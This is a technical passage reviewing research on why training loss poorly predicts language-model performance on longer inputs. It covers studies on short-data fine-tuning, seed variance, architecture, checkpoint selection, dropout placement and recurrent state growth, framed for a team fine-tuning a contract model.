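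Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, studied tasks closer to the contract team's than bracket matching is. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to choose from a numbered list of options, for example to route a support request or decide whether a document meets a condition. The short training prompts had at most about 570 words. Of the 231 test questions, 37 were longer than 1,500 tokens, and the harder ones included long policy documents. The answer was always an option number, so only the input got longer.

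| Training examples | Training steps | Long questions right (of 37) | Other questions right (of 194) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21 | 167 |
| 9,000 short | 282 | 23 | 165 |
| 21,000 short | 657 | 19 | 163 |
| 30,000 short | 938 | 17 | 161 |
| 9,000 short and 3,000 long | 375 | 22 | 163 |

When the number of short examples rose from 9,000 to 30,000, the model lost 6 of the 23 long questions it had been getting right but only 4 of the 165 others. This fits the idea that training on more short inputs can damage performance on long ones, but the evidence is thin. The fall from 23 to 17 has a p-value of 0.03, the fall from 23 to 19 a p-value of 0.13, and each result comes from a single training run. The largest short dataset also added three new kinds of question, so the amount of data was not the only thing that changed.

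The long examples included full contracts, long articles and sets of 20 paragraphs, with median lengths of 2,100 to 6,800 tokens. Li and Wagle added them to the mixture of 9,000 short examples, which had shown no decline, and the score went from 23 to 22. They conclude that the long data reversed the decline, but they did not test it with the 30,000 short examples, where the decline had occurred. The run with long data also had less than half as many training steps as the 30,000-example run, which they acknowledge may have helped.

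The evidence for including long examples is stronger for a smaller model. Qwen3-0.6B answered 7 of the 37 long questions correctly before fine-tuning, 9 after training on 9,000 short examples, and 14 when the mixture also included the 3,000 long ones. The small gain from short examples alone presumably came from the model still learning how to do the task at all. The effect of training on short examples may therefore depend on how well the original model already handled long inputs.

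These problems did not show up in the loss. In another run, the 4B model was trained once on each of 95,461 short examples, about half of which involved classifying what a user wanted. Its validation loss on one of the datasets they came from fell from 0.65 to 0.001, but its accuracy on the 231 test questions fell from 81.4% to 74.9%, and its score on the long ones fell from 21 to 17. Length explains only part of this decline, because the model also became biased towards answering "yes".

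Removing part of the loss function produced an even clearer mismatch between validation loss and behavior. Li and Wagle normally added a penalty that kept the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. Without it, the loss counted only the choice between options and ignored whatever came after the answer. The validation loss on that choice was nearly the same without the penalty (0.421) as with it (0.410). But when the 4B model trained without the penalty generated text freely, it kept writing after its answer on 35 of the 37 long questions and 34 of the 194 others. The model trained with the penalty did this on none of them. The training data for both models included long inputs, so the problem came from the tokens that the loss left out.

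### Short answers in training, long ones in use

Training on short answers can also make a model's answers shorter on unrelated tasks. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three models of about four billion parameters on new facts from engineering documents and biomedical articles. Each training run used 9,600 questions with answers averaging about 30 tokens. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens.

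After fine-tuning, the models wrote much less. The following results are averages over the three models and two subjects.

| Test | Median words before | Median words after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 190 | 20 | −44.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 242 | 42 | −28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 122 | 54 | −36.0 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 46 | 23 | −30.5 |
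| MMLU (multiple choice) | no written answer | no written answer | −0.4 |

One prompt asked for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote 155 words in lower case, but the fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

MMLU scores barely changed because the experimenters calculated them by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Like the training loss, this method measures the model's predictions after text supplied to it. The damage appeared only when the model had to write its own answer.

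Shi and colleagues also compared 60 models that they had fine-tuned with ten different methods. Methods that shortened answers more tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation between relative answer length and change in accuracy ranged from 0.77 for instruction following to 0.84 for reasoning, with mathematics in between. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

Brevity may have caused some of the failures, for instance because the models no longer wrote out their working, but other results suggest that it was not the only cause. On IFEval, the pass rate fell by 11 points for instructions about length, but by 55 points or more for several other kinds, such as those about format. Among questions that the original model had answered correctly, the fine-tuned models failed more often when their answers were much longer or much shorter than the original's. In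 further runs, where the models also trained on general instructions with answers from a public dataset, their mathematics answers kept their original length, but accuracy still fell by 4.3 points. Shortening may therefore be partly a sign that the model has moved away from its earlier way of answering.

In this study, "longer" means answers longer than those in the fine-tuning data, on tasks the data did not cover. The study does not cover long inputs. For the contract team, which trains on 40-token answers, the risk would arise when a user asks the same model for a two-page summary.

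### What pretraining on long text supplies

Whether the contract model works at 20,000 tokens may depend more on its pretraining than on the team's own data. Developers often finish pretraining with a stage on long sequences, known as context extension. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes extending their context from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps, each using 50 to 63 billion tokens of training. The developers also raised the base of the rotary encoding from 500,000 to 4 million, which makes most pairs turn more slowly. The data included long documents and artificial tasks, such as putting a document's shuffled sections back in order. Such training gives a model practice with large distances and with answers that depend on distant text, both of which short fine-tuning examples lack.

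Some models have kept their long-input ability after fine-tuning on short examples. *Shuffle the Context* (2026) describes training Qwen-3-4B on long text and then fine-tuning it for one pass on Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and answers. The model still scored 75.5 on RULER at 128K tokens and 64.4 at 256K. The paper also compares several methods of long-text training, and its own method still outperformed the standard one after the fine-tuning. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on short data can preserve performance on long inputs. Its own experiments follow their setup and start from a Llama 3 model whose context had already been extended to 512K tokens by further pretraining.

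Fine-tuning can also undo much of a model's ability to use long texts. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, which keep ordinary attention in a few layers. The other layers use less computation by compressing earlier text into a fixed-size memory. They fine-tuned these models on mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, then asked them to retrieve a fact planted in a long text. On one version of this test at 256K tokens, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 9.4%, while mathematical reasoning improved.

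Their explanation starts from how fine-tuning changes attention. Two weight matrices produce the vectors that attention compares, called the query (for the current token) and the key (for an earlier one), and every pair of tokens contributes to the update of those matrices. A pair's contribution depends on how strongly a small change in its score would affect the loss. In written-out mathematics, each step depends mainly on the step before. If the reasoning behaves like a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, then under some further assumptions the average effect at a distance of τ tokens satisfies

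$$g(\tau)\le C\,e^{-\tau/W}$$

where C and W are constants. The bound shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every W tokens, so nearby pairs dominate the updates. But the same matrices also produce the scores for distant pairs. Fine-tuning can therefore disturb long-range retrieval while it improves the next step of a proof, and nothing in the loss corrects the disturbance.

An exponential decay fitted the measurements on a 2-billion-parameter model well. Copying the original query and key matrices back into a fine-tuned 5-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on a harder retrieval test at 256K tokens from 65.4% to 76.4%, while its reasoning remained strong. This is good evidence that changes to those matrices caused at least some of the damage. The decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also observed it during pretraining. Hybrid models may also be unusually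 fragile, since they rely on only a few attention layers for retrieval.

The fine-tuning data may matter as well. The Qwen model in *Shuffle the Context* was fine-tuned on general instructions, while the hybrid models were fine-tuned on written-out mathematics, in which each step depends on the one before. But the models also differed in architecture, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the contrast came from the data.

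## Choosing between models with similar training loss

A fine-tuning project often produces several models, which may differ in random seed, pretrained starting model or training examples. Teams usually keep the one with the lowest training loss. For longer sequences, this can be no better than picking at random, and when the models were trained on different data, it can mean picking the worse one.

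### Runs that differ only in the seed

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, with 25 million parameters, from scratch to add two numbers. The training data was 30 million sums with numbers of up to 40 digits. Ten runs used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. After 10,000 of the 50,000 training steps, all ten had a training loss close to zero and were perfect on new sums of the trained lengths. On 100-digit numbers, the best run gave the exact answer more than 98% of the time, while two runs were almost always wrong.

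The training losses did not show which of the ten runs was best. The experimenters could identify it only because they tested all ten at 100 digits. Someone choosing from the losses alone would have had a one in ten chance of picking it.

Exact match exaggerates some of the differences between the runs, because small error rates add up over 100 digits. A model with independent errors in 1% of digits would get only 37% of answers exactly right. In the runs that did not fail completely, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Some of the middling runs may therefore have learned nearly the same procedure as the best one but carried it out slightly less reliably. Such small differences in reliability can't explain the two runs that were almost always wrong.

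The best run depended on a recipe that made long sums resemble short ones. The model read and wrote every number with its last digit first, so each digit of the answer depended only on two digits and a carry from the step before. Each digit also had an index hint, a symbol that marked its place. With both changes, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes

a2b4 + a9b3 = a1b8

and the model can find the digits it has to add by matching letters. The hints came from an ordered list of 102 symbols, and each example used a stretch of the list that began at a random place. Training therefore covered the whole list, although no number had more than 40 digits.

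Positions received similar treatment. Instead of numbering the tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on, the experimenters drew increasing position numbers at random from a range that went beyond the longest test, so a short sum might have tokens at positions 12, 40, 41 and 97. They combined these randomised positions with an encoding called FIRE, which adds a learned amount to the attention score between a token at position i and an earlier token at position j:

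$$b(i,j)=f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,i\})}\right),\qquad \psi(x)=\log(cx+1)$$

Here f is a small neural network, and c and L are learned numbers. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a longer sequence never gives f an input outside that range.

The recipe worked only when its parts were combined. With the digits in their normal order, accuracy dropped beyond 60 digits. With three other ways of handling position, including rotary encoding, even the best of ten runs got visibly worse beyond 60 digits. Without index hints, none of the models generalised to longer sums, and some did badly even at 40 digits. Using the recipe also required knowing in advance how long the test sums would be, since the list of hints and the range of positions both had to cover that length. The contract team could randomise positions, but it has no obvious equivalent of index hints.

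To find out where the variation came from, Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained a model with each of the 15 combinations of three sets of initial weights and five orders of the training data. Accuracy on long sums varied a lot between data orders even when the initial weights were the same. Some sets of initial weights did well with almost any order, which the researchers compare to a lucky ticket. With only three sets tested, though, it is hard to say how common such weights are.

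Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained weights, which removes most of the variation from initialization. The seed still changes the order of the data and the initial values of any added matrices, such as those in LoRA. Anil and colleagues had already seen runs with similar loss differ at other lengths when they fine-tuned LaMDA models on parity, but those runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, and none did well. In the addition experiment, runs that differed only in their seed ranged from near-perfect to useless.

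Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated between training steps within a single run, while accuracy at the trained lengths stayed perfect. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters as well as the choice of run.

Model size did not reliably predict performance on longer sequences either. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits and beat one with 268 million. Training on longer examples helped much more consistently. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise beyond 10, those trained on up to 20 reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. These figures come from the best of several runs, so an average run would do worse. Still, if two models have equal training loss, the one trained on longer examples is more likely to work on longer sequences.

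### Models that differ in architecture

Addition with a 25-million-parameter model is very different from question answering with a large one. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at a more realistic scale, using OlmPool, a set of 26 language models they built with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They trained all the models on the same data in the same order, with the same tokenizer and learning rate, but varied the architecture slightly. They trained each model on 140 billion tokens in sequences of 4K or 8K tokens, then on another 10 billion in 64K-token sequences with an adjusted rotary encoding.

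On the HELMET tasks that do not require long written answers, the models' scores at 32K tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The training losses predicted these scores poorly. A straight-line fit to the loss at the end of pretraining accounted for 29% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.29), and a fit to the loss at the end of context extension accounted for 6% (R² = 0.06). With 26 models, an R² of 0.06 could be due to chance.

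The contract team's loss does not measure performance on 20,000-token contracts because none of its examples are that long. That explanation does not apply to OlmPool, whose models had trained on 64K-token sequences and were tested at half that length. The loss during context extension included predictions from long contexts, yet it was a worse guide than the loss from before the models had seen any long sequences.

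A likely reason is that most tokens in a long document are easy to predict from the text just before them. The few tokens that depend on distant text barely affect the average loss, so a small difference in how well two models predict ordinary text can outweigh a large difference on those tokens. Bertsch and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their short benchmarks were weak predictors. A version of perplexity that counts only the tokens that depend on distant text did agree closely with HELMET.

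They also tried other measurements that a developer could make before context extension.

| Predictor | R² with HELMET at 32K |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of context extension | 0.06 |
| Average over 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| HELMET at 8K, before context extension | 0.32 |
| Perplexity on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.39 |
| Number of harmful architectural choices, from 0 to 4 | 0.67 |

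WikiText had the highest R² of 11 text samples, so its figure is probably an overestimate. Samples of academic text and code, which one might expect to depend more on distant context, had an R² of 0.20 or less. Even scores on the short version of HELMET did not reveal differences of more than ten points at 32K.

The best predictor was a count of how many of four attention-limiting design choices a model used. The choices are rescaling the query and key vectors to a standard size before comparing them, which makes training more stable; letting several query vectors share one set of keys, which saves memory; restricting most layers to the last 4,096 tokens; and pretraining on 4K-token sequences instead of 8K. Most of them do little harm alone. Restricting layers to recent tokens lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without shared keys, but by an average of 9 points in models with them.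 When the researchers predicted each model's score from a line fitted to the other 25, the count still had an R² of 0.61. But they chose the count after looking at these same 26 models, so it needs a test on new ones.

More training on long sequences did not remove the differences. The researchers repeated context extension with different amounts of data on the weakest architecture and one modelled on Llama 3. After 50 billion tokens, the weakest architecture still scored lower than the Llama-style one had after 1 billion.

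This matters most to the contract team when it chooses a pretrained model to fine-tune. A model's published description usually includes the relevant design choices, which may be a better guide to how the model handles long inputs than a small difference in loss. But the team can't rank released models by the count, because the models also differ in their data and in how long they were trained.

OlmPool contains four pairs of models that differ only in their initial weights. HELMET scores at 32K differed by 1.2 to 4.5 points within these pairs. The seed therefore mattered much less than in the addition experiment, perhaps because HELMET averages over many tasks and because all these models had trained at the tested length. Paired models also had almost the same losses and perplexities. The differences averaged less than 3% of the range across the whole set, so these measures were little help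 in choosing between the models in a pair.

### Models that differ in their training data

When two models are fine-tuned on different data, the one with the lower training loss may be the worse model. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected about 500,000 difficult mathematics problems and had two open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solve them. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer, all shorter than 32K tokens. They then fine-tuned four pretrained models on each set of solutions, with the same settings and about the same number of steps.

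Training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on the DeepSeek solutions but levelled off at around 0.6 on the gpt-oss solutions. Yet all four models had higher average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the gpt-oss solutions than after training on the DeepSeek solutions. The difference was about 5 percentage points for the three Qwen models and 21 for Llama3.1-8B (50.5% against 29.5%).

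Li and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the gap. The models trained on DeepSeek solutions might have needed more training, but tripling the number of steps, until scores stopped improving, did not close the gap. Because DeepSeek's solutions are longer, these models might also have been reaching the limit on answer length, but raising that limit from 32K to 96K tokens did not close the gap either.

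The difference in loss comes largely from the share of tokens that are very easy to predict. After fine-tuning on the DeepSeek solutions, about 75% of their tokens had a loss below 0.1. Many of these are routine steps in a calculation, such as the 5 in "3 + 2 = 5". The harder tokens tend to be words that set the direction of the argument, such as "Thus" or "Perhaps". On a selection of these words, the average loss after fine-tuning was 1.53 for the DeepSeek solutions and 1.78 for the gpt-oss ones. This relative gap is much smaller than the one in overall loss.

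The mixture of hard and easy tokens can change the average loss considerably on its own. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 1.6 on every hard token and 0.02 on every easy token. Its average loss is 0.26 if 15% of the tokens are hard and 0.57 if 35% are hard. These averages are close to the two observed losses, although the model's loss on each kind of token is the same in both cases.

The contract team could produce the same effect by accident. If it added a fixed 40-token disclaimer to every 40-token answer, the model would soon memorise the disclaimer, and the average loss would fall by almost half even though the answers were no better.

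Losses on different datasets are also not comparable because each dataset has its own lowest achievable loss. This minimum is above zero because even a perfect model of how someone writes cannot predict every word, since the writer could have continued in several ways. Nobody knows exactly what the minimum is for a given dataset, and a loss of 0.6 might be closer to it on one dataset than 0.3 is on another. Scoring both models on the same held-out text removes this problem but introduces another, because the text will resemble one model's training data more than the other's.

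To explain why models learned more from the gpt-oss solutions, Li and colleagues point to how often DeepSeek's solutions jump between ideas. About 33% of the steps in DeepSeek's solutions proposed a new approach, compared with 23% in the gpt-oss solutions, and the fine-tuned models learned the same pattern. Removing the solutions with the most jumps raised scores, but with the same limit on answer length, it closed less than half of the gap for the two Qwen models they tried, so something else must account for the rest.

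The experiment tests harder problems and does not isolate length, but one of its control runs is relevant to length. When the researchers removed the longest 20% of the DeepSeek solutions, average scores fell by 2.9 to 6.5 points. The longest solutions probably belong to the hardest problems, so losing those problems may have caused some of the decline. Even so, a team that removes its longest examples to save memory may be discarding some of its most useful ones.

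### When in-distribution performance is a good guide

Zhou, Alon and colleagues contrast their ten runs with earlier work that treated in-distribution loss as a reliable predictor of out-of-distribution performance. They cite *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) for that view, but the paper mainly explains why the prediction fails. Its standard illustration is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The classifier learns to rely on the background, and its accuracy collapses when the backgrounds are swapped.

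The analysis covers tasks where the animal's shape is enough to classify every training image, and gives two reasons why a classifier may still use the background. First, training tends to favour small weights, and using the background for most images, with corrections for the exceptions, can take smaller weights than using shape for all of them. Second, the classifier learns to use the background early in training because doing so quickly reduces the loss. By the time it fits the data well, the updates are so small that removing this reliance takes exponentially long. In both cases, the classifier can reach a low training loss and still fail when the background changes.

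Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence for the optimistic view in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on new images from the training distribution against its accuracy on a different distribution. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a later recreation of it, R² was 0.997. For satellite images from later years, judged by the worst-performing region of the world, it was 0.984. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of data moved it along the same line.

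The models usually lost accuracy on the new images, but the line means that their ranking carries over, and the ranking is what matters when choosing between models.

The pattern did not hold when models had to detect tumours in images of tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten runs. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so a plausible explanation is that equally accurate models relied on different cues, only some of which still worked at the new hospital.

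The ten addition runs resemble the tissue models more than the CIFAR-10 ones. Even a perfect straight-line relation could not have ranked them, because all ten had the same in-distribution score of 100%. Different ways of doing the task can also give identical results at the trained lengths, as rules A and B do for parity.

In-distribution performance is most useful for choosing between models when they differ clearly on it and when the abilities that improve it are also needed on the new inputs. A model that often misreads clauses in 2,000-token contracts is unlikely to do better on 20,000-token ones, so a high validation loss is a good reason to discard a run. Small differences in loss among the remaining runs are a poor reason to prefer one over another.

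Pretraining can complicate the comparison further. In a test on photographs of wild animals, the linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at new camera locations was different for models pretrained on a large general image collection than for models trained from scratch. Two models with the same in-distribution accuracy could thus have different expected accuracy at new locations, depending on their earlier training. Similarly, two fine-tuned models with similar training loss could perform differently on longer sequences if one was pretrained on many more long documents.

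Some evidence from language models also supports the optimistic view. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that in-distribution loss predicted a model's loss on code better than several geometric measures of its weights and internal representations did. This result is about a change in the kind of text, and it doesn't show how well in-distribution loss predicts performance on longer text.

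The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025), which studied OPT and OLMo2 models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It tested the models at checkpoints throughout training, using one dataset like the training data and seven from other sources. Scores on the first dataset tracked scores on the others to some extent, but with large exceptions. After fine-tuning on one dataset, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 96.1% on new examples from it and 86.0% on a second dataset. It scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing, on a third dataset built from pairs of sentences with similar wording.

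They then tested whether a checkpoint that did better than expected on one unfamiliar dataset also did better than expected on the others. For each dataset, they predicted a checkpoint's score from its in-distribution score, subtracted the prediction from its actual score, and correlated these differences across datasets. The correlations were positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. All the models trained on at most 128 examples of a single task, so the results may not hold for larger projects. But they suggest that one out-of-distribution test may not predict the result of another, so a model that does well on long contracts may still do badly on long email threads.

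### Comparing predictions from two context lengths

*Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called long-short misalignment, which is meant to predict performance on long sequences better than the loss does, without needing long texts. It is based on the idea that a model's prediction should not change much when the model sees slightly more of the preceding text.

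This idea came from two toy tasks. The researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 10 bits and tested them on strings of up to 50. Models that predicted the average of the bits could generalise well to longer strings, but models that predicted the string's length failed. An average always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the correct length of a longer string is a number the model never had to produce in training. When the model instead had to predict 1 divided by the square root of the length, which stays in a narrow range, it was almost perfect up to 35 bits.

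To apply the idea to language, one takes a passage and gives the model only its last ℓ₁ tokens, then only its last ℓ₂ tokens. Both lengths lie between half the maximum training length and the maximum. For the contract model, these might be the last 1,200 and the last 1,800 tokens of the same contract. The model predicts the next token each time. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities over the vocabulary, the misalignment is

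$$-\sum_v \big(p_v\log q_v+q_v\log p_v\big)$$

averaged over many passages and pairs of lengths. Lower values are better.

Du and colleagues computed it for seven models and compared it with the models' scores on LongBench-E, a collection of tasks with average lengths between 5K and 32K tokens. The table gives each model's loss on a collection of books, measured at that model's maximum training length.

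| Model | Loss | Misalignment | LongBench-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2.1 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.9 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| RandomPos | 2.0 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Yarn-Llama-2-7B-8k | 2.0 | 2.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-7B-8k | 1.7 | 2.8 | 24.2 |
| CLEX-LLaMA-4K | 1.9 | 2.4 | 32.7 |

Misalignment correlated more strongly than the loss with the LongBench-E score (−0.85 versus −0.55) and with perplexity on 16K-token texts (0.85 versus 0.62). It seems useful for comparing models such as Llama2-7B and CLEX-LLaMA-4K, which have the same loss but very different misalignment and scores.

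Seven models are too few to show which correlation is stronger. The standard 95% interval for the correlation of −0.85 runs from −0.98 to −0.27, and the interval for −0.55 runs from −0.92 to 0.35, so the two overlap substantially. RandomPos and Qwen-7B-8k have the same misalignment, but one scored 9.2 and the other 24.2. The seven models also come from different developers and differ in much more than their loss. Nobody has shown that misalignment can identify the best of ten runs of the same model.

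The formula also measures both how much p and q disagree and how uncertain they are. When they are identical, it gives twice their entropy, a measure of that uncertainty. Two identical predictions that split evenly between two tokens get 1.39, while two that give one token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 get 0.65. A model can therefore lower its misalignment just by being more confident. Subtracting the entropies of p and q would leave only their disagreement, and it would be useful to test whether the correlation still holds with that measure.

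Du and colleagues tested the effect of reducing misalignment directly during training, though they do not claim that the correlation is causal. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 4K-token sequences of books and added the misalignment measure to the loss. After 200 steps, a weight of 0.1 had raised the LongBench-E score from 24.7 to 26.6, and a weight of 0.3 had raised it to 27.1, but a weight of 1.0 had lowered it to 19.9. The gains are modest, but the results suggest that the measure captures something useful and that weighting it too heavily does harm.

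Favoring low misalignment can do harm because earlier text sometimes should change the prediction. If a contract defines "the Supplier" 1,500 tokens before the end, a good model will answer differently given the last 1,800 tokens than given the last 1,200. In the extreme case of parity, Rule A, which is correct at every length, gives different answers for the last 12 and the last 18 bits of a random string half the time. At 99% confidence, its misalignment on those two lengths would average 4.6, worse than any model in the table. Rule B would get the same value, because the two rules agree on every string of up to 20 bits and the measure uses no longer strings.

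## Deciding when to stop training

A training run also produces many models, because developers save checkpoints as it proceeds. They usually keep the one with the lowest validation loss, and many stop the run once that loss has failed to improve for several checks in a row, which is called early stopping. Either practice can leave the contract team with a model that does poorly on 20,000-token contracts, because performance on longer sequences can peak well before the validation loss reaches its minimum or improve long after it has flattened.

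### A peak in the middle of training

Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained transformers with 400 million parameters from scratch. They used 40 billion tokens of training data in sequences of 2K tokens and trained for about 80,000 steps. During training, they measured the models' RULER scores at 4K to 8K tokens, two to four times the training length.

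With weight decay, a standard setting, performance on longer texts peaked at around 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps with a RULER score 55% higher, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its maximum. The researchers lowered the learning rate only over the last fifth of training, after performance had peaked, so lowering it can't have started the decline.

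Performance at the trained length was a poor indicator of performance on longer text. At the end of training, the setting with weight decay scored 40.4 on RULER at 2K tokens but only 3.1 at 4K. Vasylenko and colleagues describe this as overfitting to length, in which a model keeps fitting text of the trained length while it gets worse on longer text. Each of their training curves shows the best of three seeds, which they chose to show that even these models declined. The steps at which scores peaked may therefore not be typical.

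Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\,u$$

Here u is the update calculated from the loss, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Developers use weight decay because large weights often go with overfitting. In these runs η was 0.0006 for most of training and λ was 0.1, so decay shrank each weight by 0.006% per step. A weight that received no updates from the loss would shrink by 45% in 10,000 steps.

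This suggests that weight decay may contribute to the harm, though nobody has tested this here. A loss on short sequences does nothing to maintain weights that matter only for long ones, so weight decay would gradually shrink them toward zero. It can't be the full explanation, because the model without weight decay also declined.

### Dropout and its placement

Dropout is another standard protection against overfitting. During training, it sets each number in a vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. Developers turn it off when the model is in use.

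The effect of dropout depends on whether it comes before or after normalisation, a step in which a transformer divides each vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry). Common implementations apply dropout first. Suppose every entry of a vector is 1 and the dropout rate p is 0.3. Dropout turns 30% of the entries into 0 and the rest into 1.43. Their average is still 1, but their root mean square rises to 1.20, so normalisation lowers the average to 0.84. When the model is in use, dropout is off and the average stays at 1. The next layer therefore learns from inputs with a systematically lower average than those it later receives.

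In a real transformer the mismatch is smaller, because dropout affects only the latest layer's contribution to the vector. Vasylenko and colleagues show that, for wide layers and under simplifying assumptions, the average shrinks by the factor

$$c=\left(1+\frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2}$$

where κ is the mean square of that contribution divided by the mean square of the whole vector. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the factor is 0.91.

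Applying dropout after normalisation removes this mismatch in the average, but the values still vary more in training than in use. The researchers therefore also tested VPAD, a version that rescales and shifts the values to correct most of the extra variation.

In the 400-million-parameter models, dropout before normalisation did worse than no dropout on a simple retrieval test and on the loss for longer texts. Dropout after normalisation did better, and VPAD did best. VPAD's final RULER scores were 44.2 at 2K tokens and 34.8 at 4K. But its loss within the trained 2K tokens was slightly higher than the other models', so a developer choosing by that loss would have rejected VPAD.

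They then applied the same methods to SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters. They took a checkpoint from before its context extension, trained only on 4K-token sequences, and continued pretraining it on a billion tokens in sequences of the same length. They also restricted attention in the layers with rotary encoding to the last 4,096 tokens, while the layers without position encoding could still attend to the whole text.

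| Setting in continued pretraining | RULER at 4K | RULER at 8K | RULER at 32K | Simple retrieval at 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neither weight decay nor dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 | 100.0 |
| VPAD | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |

The dropout rate was 0.3 in the last three rows. The perfect retrieval score was at 64 times the training length, but the model only had to find one planted fact. On the broader RULER tasks, even the best model lost almost a third of its score when the length doubled from 4K to 8K. Dropout also reduced performance at the trained length. A rate of 0.1 reduced it less but helped much less at 16K tokens and beyond. All the dropout runs used the restricted attention layers, so they do not show what dropout would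 do for an unmodified SmolLM3.

Removing weight decay made no difference in this shorter run, so a team that fine-tunes a finished model should not expect much from turning it off.

These results conflict with the earlier addition experiments, in which Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 0.2 severely harmed length generalisation, so they trained without dropout. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the harm to dropout's placement before normalisation. This explanation is plausible, but repeating the addition experiment with dropout after normalisation would test it directly.

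### Internal states that training never reached

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) had already seen the same kind of decline in recurrent models. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, they trained a Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and compared checkpoints from 4.25 to 34 billion tokens of training. They counted a model as generalising to longer texts if its perplexity at later positions never rose above its best value within the trained length.

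The model lost this ability only after at least 7.5 times the compute-optimal amount of training, which is the amount of data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. Under the rule used in the study, the compute-optimal amount is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.7 billion tokens for this model, so the failure appeared after roughly 13 billion tokens. Developers often train well past the compute-optimal point because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

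The same rule gives a compute-optimal amount of about 8 billion tokens for the 400-million-parameter transformers. The one with weight decay peaked at roughly 6 to 14 billion tokens, or about 0.8 to 1.8 times that amount. The two studies measured different things, but their results give no reason to expect that one multiple is safe for all models.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu explain the failure by the states a recurrent model passes through. The state h is the model's fixed-size memory, which it updates with each token:

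$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^{\top}h_t$$

Here x is the input and y is the output. A determines how much of the old state remains, B determines what the new token adds, and C maps the state to the output. Standard training starts every sequence with an all-zero state.

In an invented example, a model's state is a single number. At each token, the model keeps 99.95% of the state and adds 1, so the state reaches 1,282 after 2,048 tokens and 1,967 after 8,192. If the training sequences are 2,048 tokens long, the model never has to produce an output from a state above 1,282 during training, and the training loss doesn't show whether it can. Real models show similar growth. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048-token sequences, the spread of values in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

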